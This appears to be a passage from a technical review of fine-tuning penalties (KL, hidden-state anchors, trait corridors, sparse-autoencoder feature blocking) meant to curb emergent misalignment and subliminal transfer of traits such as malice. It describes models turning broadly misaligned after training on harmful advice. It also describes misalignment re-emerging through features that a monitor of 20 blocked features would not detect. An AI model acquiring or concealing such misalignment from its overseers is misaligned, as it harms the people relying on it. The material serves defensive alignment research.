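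A developer can add either anchor to supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example answers instead of maximising a reward. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, the two objectives to minimise are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{feat}}\,\|h-h_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2,$$

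where $h$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two models' hidden states at the chosen layers, joined into one long list.

*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, by Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), proposed the feature-distance penalty and called it LDIFS. They studied CLIP, a network that matches images with text. After fine-tuning on one kind of picture, such as satellite images, CLIP became worse at recognising other things. To measure this, they froze the image network, trained a linear classifier on its features for another task, and compared the classifier's accuracy before and after fine-tuning. This test detects knowledge that remains in the features even if they no longer line up with CLIP's text network.

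Across ten fine-tuning tasks, LDIFS reduced this forgetting without making CLIP worse at the new task. It worked better than penalizing the distance between the old and new weights, previously the best method. Preserving only the last layer's features was ineffective, so Mukhoti and colleagues compared features from several layers.

Each penalty misses some changes to the model. The output penalty misses changes in the hidden states that don't affect answers to the training prompts, even though they may change answers to other prompts.

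The feature distance has the opposite weakness, because it treats all directions alike. Suppose a hidden state contains 4,000 numbers, and the log-odds of a flattering reply rise by one for each unit the state moves in one particular direction. Moving 4.6 units in that direction raises the share of flattering replies from 1% to 50%, and the squared distance is 21. Moving each of the 4,000 numbers up or down by 0.1 at random gives a squared distance of 40, but typically changes that share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The feature distance therefore penalises the harmless change almost twice as much. The KL divergence is 1.61 nats for the increase in flattery and about 0.00005 nats for the random change.

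### Emergent misalignment under each penalty

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared the two penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. They fine-tuned it separately on four sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples and trained only a small set of added weights. They computed both penalties by comparing the models on these same examples. The feature distance covered every fifth layer and all token positions.

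To test for broad misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues asked each model eight open-ended questions, unrelated to the training data, in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also had GPT-4o-mini score replies to 30 unseen questions from each training domain, to measure how well the model had learned the narrow harmful task. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies.

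| Training data | Broad, no penalty | Broad, KL | Broad, feature distance | Narrow, no penalty | Narrow, KL | Narrow, feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 51.3 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by more than 90% on every set, while the feature distance changed it by less than 10% in either direction. The KL penalty also made replies to the general questions more coherent. After legal training, for example, the share of incoherent replies fell from 22.7% to 2.3%, so the drop in misalignment did not come from replies that were too incoherent to count.

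KL also reduced how much the model learned of the narrow task, by 31% to 62%. The narrow task was harmful here, so a developer might welcome the reduction. Kaczér and colleagues count it as a drawback because a company that lets customers fine-tune its models wants those customers to be able to teach a model unusual behaviour in one area without changing it everywhere else.

The balance between the two effects depends on the penalty's weight and on the data, as the results for code and legal advice show.

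| KL weight | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Legal, broad | Legal, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 | 51.6 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A weight of 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment from the code-trained model and left the narrow behaviour almost intact. No weight did this for legal advice, where broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour declined together. The main comparison used a weight of 0.1.

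Kaczér and colleagues tried five weights from 0.01 to 1 for the feature-distance penalty. Broad misalignment after legal training stayed between 25.3% and 26.9%, and narrow misalignment also barely changed. The penalty may have been too weak at every setting to restrain the model, or the hidden states may have stayed close to the original model's while the behaviour changed. Measuring how far the hidden states moved would distinguish these explanations.

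With the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, KL reduced broad misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8% after legal training and from 40.8% to 2.9% after security training. That experiment did not include the feature distance.

### How far to trust the scores

Each score in these tables comes from a single run. The setting with legal data and a KL weight of 0.1 appears in both tables, with 2.2% broad misalignment in one and 3.0% in the other. Variation of that size could explain smaller differences, but not the gap between KL and the feature distance.

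The absolute rates also depend on the judge. Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of the replies with the larger GPT-4o, which shifted the scores but didn't change the ranking of the methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates of emergent misalignment change substantially when researchers rescore identical replies with different judges or thresholds. The usual test also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

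Details of the training data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of that effect came from differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### What the output penalty kept the model from learning

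Kaczér and colleagues also tested the penalties on harmless tasks. One was simplifying arithmetic expressions whose symbols had new meanings. For example, "+" might mean multiplication, so "4 + 2" would equal 8. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Meaning of the symbols | Before training | No penalty | KL | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
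| Redefined, level 1 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| Redefined, level 2 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 | 34.9 |
| Redefined, level 3 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 37.7 |

With KL, the model learned nothing about the redefined symbols. An output anchor penalizes the answers this task requires, because the original model gives them very low probabilities.

The printed formula doesn't predict such a complete failure, though. Suppose the original model gives the required token a probability of one in a million. With a KL weight of 0.1, the training loss for that token is lowest when its probability is about 68% under reverse KL, or 91% under forward KL. The penalty should therefore make the new rule harder to learn, but not impossible. The code may have summed the divergence over tokens but averaged the ordinary loss, which would make the penalty much stronger than its weight suggests. Or the penalty may have slowed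 learning so much that one pass through the data wasn't enough.

The feature distance again gave nearly the same results as no penalty. This supports the idea that this penalty was too weak, because learning new meanings for arithmetic symbols should require some change in the hidden states.

KL did not prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model had to find each answer in a short passage. It got none exactly right before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.6% with KL and 39.5% with the feature distance. These figures also come from single runs. The task probably suited an output anchor better than the arithmetic did, because the original model already copies words from passages. The model had to learn more Faroese and a new answer format, but nothing that contradicted what it already knew.

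The penalty's weight also mattered in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with three random seeds. Without a penalty, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With KL weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, its final accuracy was 88%, 78% and 61%, so the highest weight left it slightly worse than before training.

### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

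A model fine-tuned only on bad legal advice often becomes misaligned more generally, even though it could learn to give bad advice only on legal questions. Kaczér and colleagues summarise an explanation by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), which is that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the model's weights than misalignment in one area and is a more stable solution.

A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer depend on two weights. A general weight counts in full on every prompt, while a legal weight counts at half strength and only on legal prompts. At first, 1% of answers are harmful on both legal and other prompts. Training on legal examples changes the general weight twice as fast as the legal weight, because it has twice the effect on those examples. 80% of any increase in the log-odds on legal prompts therefore carries over to all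 other prompts. By the time 99% of legal answers are harmful, 94% of answers to other prompts are harmful too. Training could have produced the same legal answers by changing only the legal weight, but the total change to the weights would have been more than twice as large.

A penalty on legal prompts alone can reduce broad harm in this toy model because the two kinds of behaviour share the general weight. If the penalty stops the legal rate at 50%, the rate on other prompts reaches only 29%. The penalty lowers both rates, and lowers the broad one more, as KL did in the experiments.

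In real networks, too, much of the change from fine-tuning appears to be shared across prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states before and after narrow harmful fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts were similar, with moderate to high overlap in direction. Anchoring the model on the training prompts can therefore affect its behaviour on other prompts, but it does so by restricting a change that the narrow task also uses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as an open question.

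Soligo and colleagues also used a KL penalty on drift from the reference model to suppress broad misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the broad behaviour returned after very little further training without the penalty. The toy model would also lose its protection in later training. Even if a penalty had kept the general weight near its starting value, further training on legal examples without the penalty would again change it twice as fast as the legal weight.

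### Choosing different prompts

Training on ordinary prompts alongside the harmful ones is another way to favour narrow learning. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in harmless examples equal to 5% of the training set. Their best version left out refusals and chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. Broad misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5% across the four sets, while narrow misalignment stayed about the same as without any protection.

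In another version, the original model wrote the answers to the added prompts. Training on a reference model's samples acts as a forward-KL anchor, as in DDRL, and here the anchor covered ordinary prompts. With 5% of such data, broad misalignment was 0.8% after training on code, 2.5% after legal advice, 4.5% after medical advice and 1.6% after security advice. The model again learned the narrow behaviour fully.

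The contrast with the KL penalty suggests that the choice of prompts matters a lot. Anchoring on the harmful examples directly opposed the narrow task, whereas anchoring on ordinary prompts left the model free to learn it. But the two methods also differed in KL direction and strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. Good behaviour on everyday questions also doesn't prove that the harm stayed within its domain, because the model may have learned to recognise the style or length of the added examples, as *An Emergent Mirage* warns.

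Kaczér and colleagues also tried steering the model during training by adding to its hidden states a vector associated with "evil" replies, so that the weights themselves would move less in that direction. This reduced broad misalignment to between 0.1% and 1.8%, but it also reduced narrow learning on three of the four sets. In the mathematics experiment, a strong version of the steering lowered accuracy to 38%, well below its starting level.

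### Preserving what a reward model can judge

Hidden-state anchors have done better where the aim was to keep a model's abilities useful outside its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained large reward models on preference labels from much smaller ones, a setup that imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They then tested each reward model on its training dataset and on others with different prompts, writing styles and labelling rules.

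Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the squared distance between the reward model's last-layer hidden states and those of the original language model, averaged over response tokens and over the numbers in each state. An output anchor would be harder to apply because the original language model produces no score to compare with the reward model's.

The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset. Each figure is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the small model that supplied the labels, averaged over three seeds.

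| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Penalty on weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchor on middle layers | 2.1 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Anchor on last layer | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

This was one of the method's best cases. Across all models and datasets, ANCHOR improved accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset in 18 of 24 comparisons with ordinary training, reduced it in five and left it unchanged in one. The average improvement was about one percentage point. In the worst case, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR was 2.6 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than its small teacher model, while with ordinary training it was about as accurate as the teacher.

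Le and colleagues also compared three weights for the anchor penalty. Performance improved with each reduction from 0.01 to 0.0001, the lowest weight they tried. The anchored model still beat the one with no anchor, so a very light penalty seems to have worked best, though the ideal weight could be even lower.

Le and colleagues mostly tested how well the reward models ranked existing responses. They did not train a language model against the improved rewards, which would have shown whether those rewards were harder to exploit.

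### Preserving what a robot can see

Robots provide a clearer example of how fine-tuning can destroy existing knowledge. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, started with models that understand images and text and trained them to control robot arms by imitating demonstrations. One robot that had learned to pick up a green mug still took the green mug in 90% of trials when told to pick up a pink one.

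Their anchor compares the fine-tuned model's hidden states at every layer with those of a frozen copy of the original model when both receive the same camera images and instructions. It covers image and text tokens, but not the learned tokens that gather information for choosing an action. The model can therefore learn new movements while its representation of the scene stays close to the original.

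Dalal and colleagues tested this anchor separately on two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions and swaps objects or their positions. LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting, camera angle and the robot's starting position. The table compares the percentage of successful trials with the anchor and with simpler ways of limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model.

| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
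|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0 | 85.1 |
| Frozen image-and-text model | 43.1 | 59.9 |
| Learning rate reduced tenfold | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Decay applied to the added weights | 62.4 | 85.6 |
| Hidden-state anchor | 68.1 | 87.3 |
| Anchor plus movement labels | 71.9 | 90.3 |

The anchor produced a larger gain than any of the simpler methods. Freezing the original model entirely did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so the task did require some change. In the last row, Dalal and colleagues also trained the model to name the direction the arm should move. Across five seeds, the difference between this full method and ordinary fine-tuning was much larger than the variation between runs, but the result for the anchor alone has less support.

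They also measured whether the hidden states had stayed similar, using a score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations and uniform scaling. For text tokens in the last layer, the score fell to 0.34 after ordinary fine-tuning. With the anchor alone, it averaged 0.95 across all layers. This confirms that the penalty was strong enough to affect the network, which the emergent-misalignment experiment left uncertain.

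On a physical robot, the full method picked up the requested pink mug in every trial but placed it successfully in only 40%. The physical experiments don't separate the anchor's contribution from that of the movement labels.

### Anchoring attention, outputs or weights

Attention determines how much a language model uses each earlier token when computing the next one. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) compared anchors on attention, output probabilities and weights while training Llama-2-7B to follow instructions. They wanted to preserve in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The attention and output anchors both compared the fine-tuned model with its base on a fixed set of prompts containing correct examples.

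Fine-tuning without an anchor did not reduce accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the anchors had no loss to prevent. The original model scored 37.1%, and the model fine-tuned without an anchor scored 37.5%. Accuracy was 36.7% with the attention anchor, 38.3% with the output anchor and 36.3% with the weight anchor. Differences of one or two percentage points are uninformative because the test had only 240 questions, and three runs with the attention anchor ranged from 31.3% to 42.9%.

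He and Hu describe anchoring as safer than an objective that trains the model to change its attention as much as possible when the examples in the prompt have the wrong labels. They expected this change to indicate that the model was using the examples. Training raised the measured change from 0.516 to 1.413, almost its theoretical maximum of 1.414, but the model answered no more accurately with correct labels than with wrong ones. Its MMLU accuracy fell to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

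Attention had concentrated on different tokens in the two cases, but often on punctuation or other text that did not help with the answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which anchor is best, but it shows that Goodhart's law also applies to internal measurements.

### Layer, inputs and strength

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Safety Anchor* that limiting average hidden-state movement can fail to prevent harmful behaviour even when the limit holds. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful examples while restricting how far its hidden states could move. Between two points in training, the share of harmful responses rose from 12% to 59%, although the average distance hardly changed. Fine-tuning on a harmless task produced a larger distance. As in the flattery example, the direction of movement mattered more than its size.

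A more targeted hidden-state anchor worked much better. Lu and colleagues took eight harmful requests that were not in the training data and penalised changes in the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each request. This state determines the first token of the reply, which often determines whether the model begins to refuse. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, the anchor reduced the average rate of harmful responses from 70.7% to 5.7%. Average performance on the harmless tasks was 78.2% with the anchor and 78.1% without it.

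The test requests came from the same collection as the eight anchor requests, so the result shows protection against a known kind of harm. Emergent misalignment can appear in answers to everyday questions that no one would think to include among the anchors. Even so, penalising squared distances between hidden states can limit harmful behaviour when the penalty covers the right states on the right prompts.

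The best layer to anchor seems to depend on the use. Mukhoti and colleagues found the last layer insufficient for preserving general visual knowledge. Le and colleagues got their best overall results from it, perhaps because a reward model computes its score directly from that layer. For Lu and colleagues, the last layer was useful because it determines the next token. Anchoring the last layer is close to anchoring the output, although it still penalises some changes in the hidden state that have little effect on the output.

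The anchors also served different purposes in these studies. One was meant to help the robot keep recognising colours and objects, and another to help the reward model keep judging unfamiliar text. These abilities depend on a wide range of features, so keeping most of those features near their original values can help. But a misaligned language model may retain nearly all its knowledge and use it to give harmful advice, so an anchor can preserve that knowledge without preventing the change in how the model uses it.

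Penalty weights are not comparable between studies either. ANCHOR averages the squared differences over tokens and over the numbers in each hidden state, while the formula Kaczér and colleagues give for LDIFS sums them. For a response of 100 tokens with 4,000 numbers in each state, the summed penalty would be 400,000 times as large as the averaged one at the same coefficient.

A fairer way to compare KL and feature distance would be to increase each penalty until both models learned the narrow task equally well, then measure broad misalignment. At the weights Kaczér and colleagues tried, the feature distance never restrained narrow learning enough for this. Their result is evidence against LDIFS as they used it, but a stronger penalty, or one that compared hidden states on ordinary prompts, might perform differently.

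## Fine-tuning experiments on anchoring a single trait or chosen features

An anchor can be much narrower than a comparison of outputs or hidden states. It can penalise changes in a single trait, such as how readily a model flatters, and leave all other changes unpenalised, so it should interfere little with useful learning. But it can work only if the developer knows which trait to anchor, and if the trait coordinate, the number that represents that trait, still reflects the model's behaviour after training.

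### Traits hidden in innocuous data

Researchers have tested this idea on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
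2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A "student", normally a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names owls far more often than it did before. A teacher told to be evil can pass on malicious answers in the same way.

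Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. For each list $r$, they measure how much better it fits the owl prompt than a set of $K$ neutral prompts:

$$G(r)=\ln P(r\,|\,\text{owl prompt})-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln P(r\,|\,\text{neutral prompt }k).$$

The teacher writes its lists under the owl prompt, so the average of $G$ equals the average KL divergence between its owl-prompted distribution and its neutral ones, which cannot be negative. Training a copy of the teacher on these lists therefore tends to push the copy towards how it would behave under the owl prompt. A single list has little influence, and the correlation between its $G$ and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. But when Liu and colleagues sorted the lists into ten groups by $G$ and trained a student on each group for 200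 steps, the correlation between a group's average $G$ and the student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, but not when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, it was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes. It depended on the system prompt too. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the base model's 9%. Liu and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results may not apply to full fine-tuning.

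### The corridor penalty

To measure a preference for owls, Liu and colleagues use ten fixed questions, such as a request to name a favourite animal in one word, and five possible answers: owl, cat, dog, tiger and whale. The score $s_j$ for question $j$ is the log-probability of "Owl" minus the average log-probability of the other four answers. (For an answer of several tokens, they use the average per token.) The trait coordinate is a weighted sum of these scores, and the drift is its change from the reference model:

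$$\delta=\sum_j w_j\big(s_j-s_j^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Liu and colleagues derive the question weights from the reference model. They run it with eight owl-loving prompts and six neutral ones, remove minor variation with a singular value decomposition, and give the most weight to the questions whose scores differ most between the two sets of prompts. If all ten questions had equal weight, a drift of 7.4 would mean that "Owl" had become about ten times as likely relative to the other animals.

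Training then adds a penalty that is zero inside a band, or corridor, and quadratic outside it:

$$\lambda\big[\max(0,\,\delta-\tau)^2+\max(0,\,-\tau-\delta)^2\big].$$

In the main experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.05, and the half-width $\tau$ was one standard error of the questions' contributions to the reference model's coordinate. With a half-width of 0.2, for example, a drift of 0.1 would add no penalty, and a drift of 7.4 would add a penalty of 0.05 × 7.2², or about 2.6. The training code checks the coordinate every five updates.

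### Results for two models

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on lists from teachers with six different traits. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the trait, averaged over three runs, and the corridor's effect, in percentage points, on accuracy on the number task.

| Model and trait | Before training | No anchor | Corridor | Change in accuracy |
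|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, malicious | 0.0 | 29.5 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama, owl | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.6 | −4.3 |
| Llama, cat | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama, dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −4.0 |
| Llama, tiger | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.5 |
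| Llama, whale | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −4.1 |
| Llama, malicious | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

In Qwen, the corridor removed most of each trait with almost no adverse effect. It also worked when the training data were solutions to mathematics problems instead of numbers, reducing the owl preference from 18.7% to 1.5%.

The Llama results are weaker. Without an anchor, only the owl preference clearly transferred, and its standard deviation across runs, 22.5 points, exceeded its average. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Yet the corridor lowered accuracy by about 4 points for every animal, including those whose preference had hardly transferred. Holding a few answers about animals steady evidently interfered with learning number sequences, perhaps because the same weights affect both.

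### The comparison with KL

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen on the malicious teacher's lists with KL penalties of five strengths.

| Penalty | Malicious answers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | – |
| Corridor | 6.4% | 0.0 |
| KL, weight 0.5 | 26.3% | −0.7 |
| KL, weight 1 | 20.1% | −3.5 |
| KL, weight 1.5 | 13.6% | −6.5 |
| KL, weight 2 | 9.9% | −8.8 |
| KL, weight 5 | 3.6% | −12.3 |

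The corridor's 6.4% and the 9.9% at a KL weight of 2 each have a standard deviation of about 5 points over three runs, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy is much clearer.

Accuracy here measures how well the student reproduces the teacher's number lists. If the KL penalty compared the models on those same lists, as such penalties usually do, it worked directly against the task. The corridor compares the models on questions about money, power and morality, which the task doesn't involve. Part of the corridor's advantage may therefore come from the choice of prompts rather than from following a single coordinate. A KL penalty computed on the corridor's questions would have separated these two explanations. The choice of prompts also seemed to matter in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments.

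### Whether the coordinate is the right one

Two controls cast doubt on how much the exact coordinate matters. In one, Liu and colleagues replaced the owl coordinate with a coordinate built from the same questions after shuffling the animal labels. In the other, they used a random direction at right angles to the owl coordinate.

| Constraint on Qwen | Drift along the owl coordinate | Owl preference |
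|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 15.4% |
| Owl coordinate | 0.0 | 2.0% |
| Coordinate with shuffled labels | 1.9 | 2.6% |
| Random direction | 3.8 | 13.0% |

The shuffled coordinate prevented nearly as much of the behaviour as the correct one, although it allowed more drift. This is plausibly because any constraint on how the model chooses among animal names makes it harder to learn a new favourite. The unanchored rate in these runs was half the 30.7% in the main comparison, which shows how unstable the effect is.

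The malice coordinate can also fail to reflect a model's behaviour. With the corridor, Qwen's drift towards malice ended at zero, but 6.4% of its answers were still malicious, compared with none before training. In another experiment, two students trained without an anchor reached the same malice coordinate, 2.17, but one gave malicious answers 33% of the time and the other 13%. The coordinate is based on five questions with fixed answers, while the behaviour test uses free answers to eight different questions, so a model can become malicious in ways that the coordinate doesn't measure.

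For owls, the questions that define the coordinate match the test more closely, and at least one of the ten also appears word for word among the 50 test questions. Rewording the defining questions did not weaken the protection, but every version still asked about favourite animals.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Fixed questions can describe only tendencies that someone has thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder offers many ready-made coordinates inside the network. It is a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from that list:

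$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\|z\|_1$, where the second term encourages $z$ to have few non-zero entries. Each entry of $z$ is a feature with its own direction in the hidden state. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or flattery.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in 2024, used such features to make an anchor cheaper. Their method, feature-level constrained preference optimisation or FPO, modifies TDPO, the DPO variant with a KL term at each token. Computing that term takes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary at every position, roughly 260 million numbers for a text of 1,024 tokens. FPO pools each feature's activation over the response and penalises

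$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in I_k}\big(\bar z_i-\bar z_i^{\,\text{ref}}\big)^2,$$

where $I_k$ contains the most active features in either model. Pooling means that a rise at one token can cancel a fall at another. FPO also keeps TDPO's practice of pulling only the rejected response in each pair back towards the reference.

On Gemma-2-2B, FPO matched the stronger version of TDPO in accuracy on preference pairs (64.1% and 64.2%) and in response diversity, while using about 17% less memory. Standard FPO is still a broad anchor because it covers whichever features are active.

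Yin and colleagues also tried constraining only chosen features. With no constraint, attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 30% of the time. The rate fell to 5% when they constrained features linked to harm and rose to 80% when they constrained features linked to safety. If a model has not yet learned to refuse, fixing its safety features in place prevents it from learning what training should teach it. However, only 5% of outputs were positive when they constrained features for positive sentiment, compared with 93% when they constrained features for negative sentiment. Preserving the starting behaviour would be unlikely to produce both results, so the constraint may have suppressed the features rather than held them in place.

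Later methods restrict which features may change. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) penalises using features that the original model did not use for a given input, but lets training strengthen or weaken the others. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) freezes the whole language model and trains only a small adapter that turns features up or down.

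Ferrao and colleagues' results suggest that it is risky to choose which features to anchor by their labels. Preference training relied more on features for style and formatting than on those for honesty and safety, so anchoring honesty features alone would have missed much of the change. Their preference training also reduced a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to zero, whereas ordinary training on the same objective left it at 78%. They suspect that the features involved in preferences and in mathematics are entangled.

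### Blocking the features behind misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a more careful selection to prevent emergent misalignment. They first fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it becomes broadly misaligned, and then compare it with the original model at layer 20 of 32:

1. Find the 250 features whose average activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most on 44 test prompts.
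2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's hidden states to see whether it causes misalignment, and reverse it in the misaligned model to see whether that repairs it.
3. Adjust the strength for the most promising features, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and keep the 20 with the largest effect.

They then fine-tune the original model again with the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{ref}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{ref}}-z_k)^2\Big],$$

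where $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. Movement in the opposite direction is free.

The 20 features from financial advice also worked for models trained on other kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. Across six domains, a strong penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% and the intended narrow behaviour by only 4%. It raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. KL penalties with weights from 0.01 to 1 gave a worse trade-off between reducing broad misalignment and preserving the narrow behaviour.

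Choosing the right features was essential. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and choosing features only by how much they had changed gave a partial reduction. This may explain why the feature-distance penalty, which treats all directions alike, failed in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, although the models and penalty strengths also differed.

### Misalignment by other routes

The protection weakened with longer training. With a penalty weight of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the data, not far below the 40% after one pass without a penalty. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so a developer who monitored only the 20 features would not have detected the misalignment.

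Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how misalignment returned despite the penalty. It still returned when they froze every layer after the twentieth, so changes to those layers were not needed. Misalignment fell to zero when they replaced the model's hidden state at layer 20 with the original model's at each generated token. The cause was therefore already present at that layer, in directions outside the 20 penalised features. They searched again and found other features there that could cause or repair misalignment. Penalising a combined set of 100 features reduced the misalignment that returned but did not eliminate it.

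Blocking a few features may delay misalignment more than prevent it. For example, suppose one pass of training raises the share of misaligned answers from 1% to 40%, and 90% of the rise in log-odds comes through the blocked features. With those features held fixed, the share would reach only 1.5% after one pass. If the remaining features kept changing at the same speed, it would reach 40% after ten passes. Misalignment actually returned faster than this, which suggests that the remaining features carried more of the effect or that training came to rely on them more.

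### Traits nobody listed

Liu and colleagues' experiment with a random direction gives a rough idea of what happens to a trait that a developer fails to list. The anchor held that direction steady, but the owl preference still reached 13.0%, compared with 15.4% without any constraint.

Listing more traits helps suppress them. When a teacher was both malicious and fond of owls, corridors on both coordinates reduced malicious answers from 43% to zero and the owl preference from 21% to 1.7%. The experiment did not include a student with only one corridor, so it did not directly test whether the other trait would still transfer. BLOCK-EM has a similar limitation, because its search for features starts from an already misaligned model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unknown traits, deliberate evasion and longer training remain open problems for their method.

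A KL penalty doesn't require a list of traits or features to preserve. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, apply a forward-KL penalty at full strength during the first of three passes through the data, then reduce it steadily to zero. They trained student models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, written by teacher models with a favourite animal. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the students' probability of naming that animal and to their accuracy on mathematics.

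| Model | Trait, no anchor | Trait, early KL | Mathematics, no anchor | Mathematics, early KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | −0.1 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | −0.1 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.3 | 4.1 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
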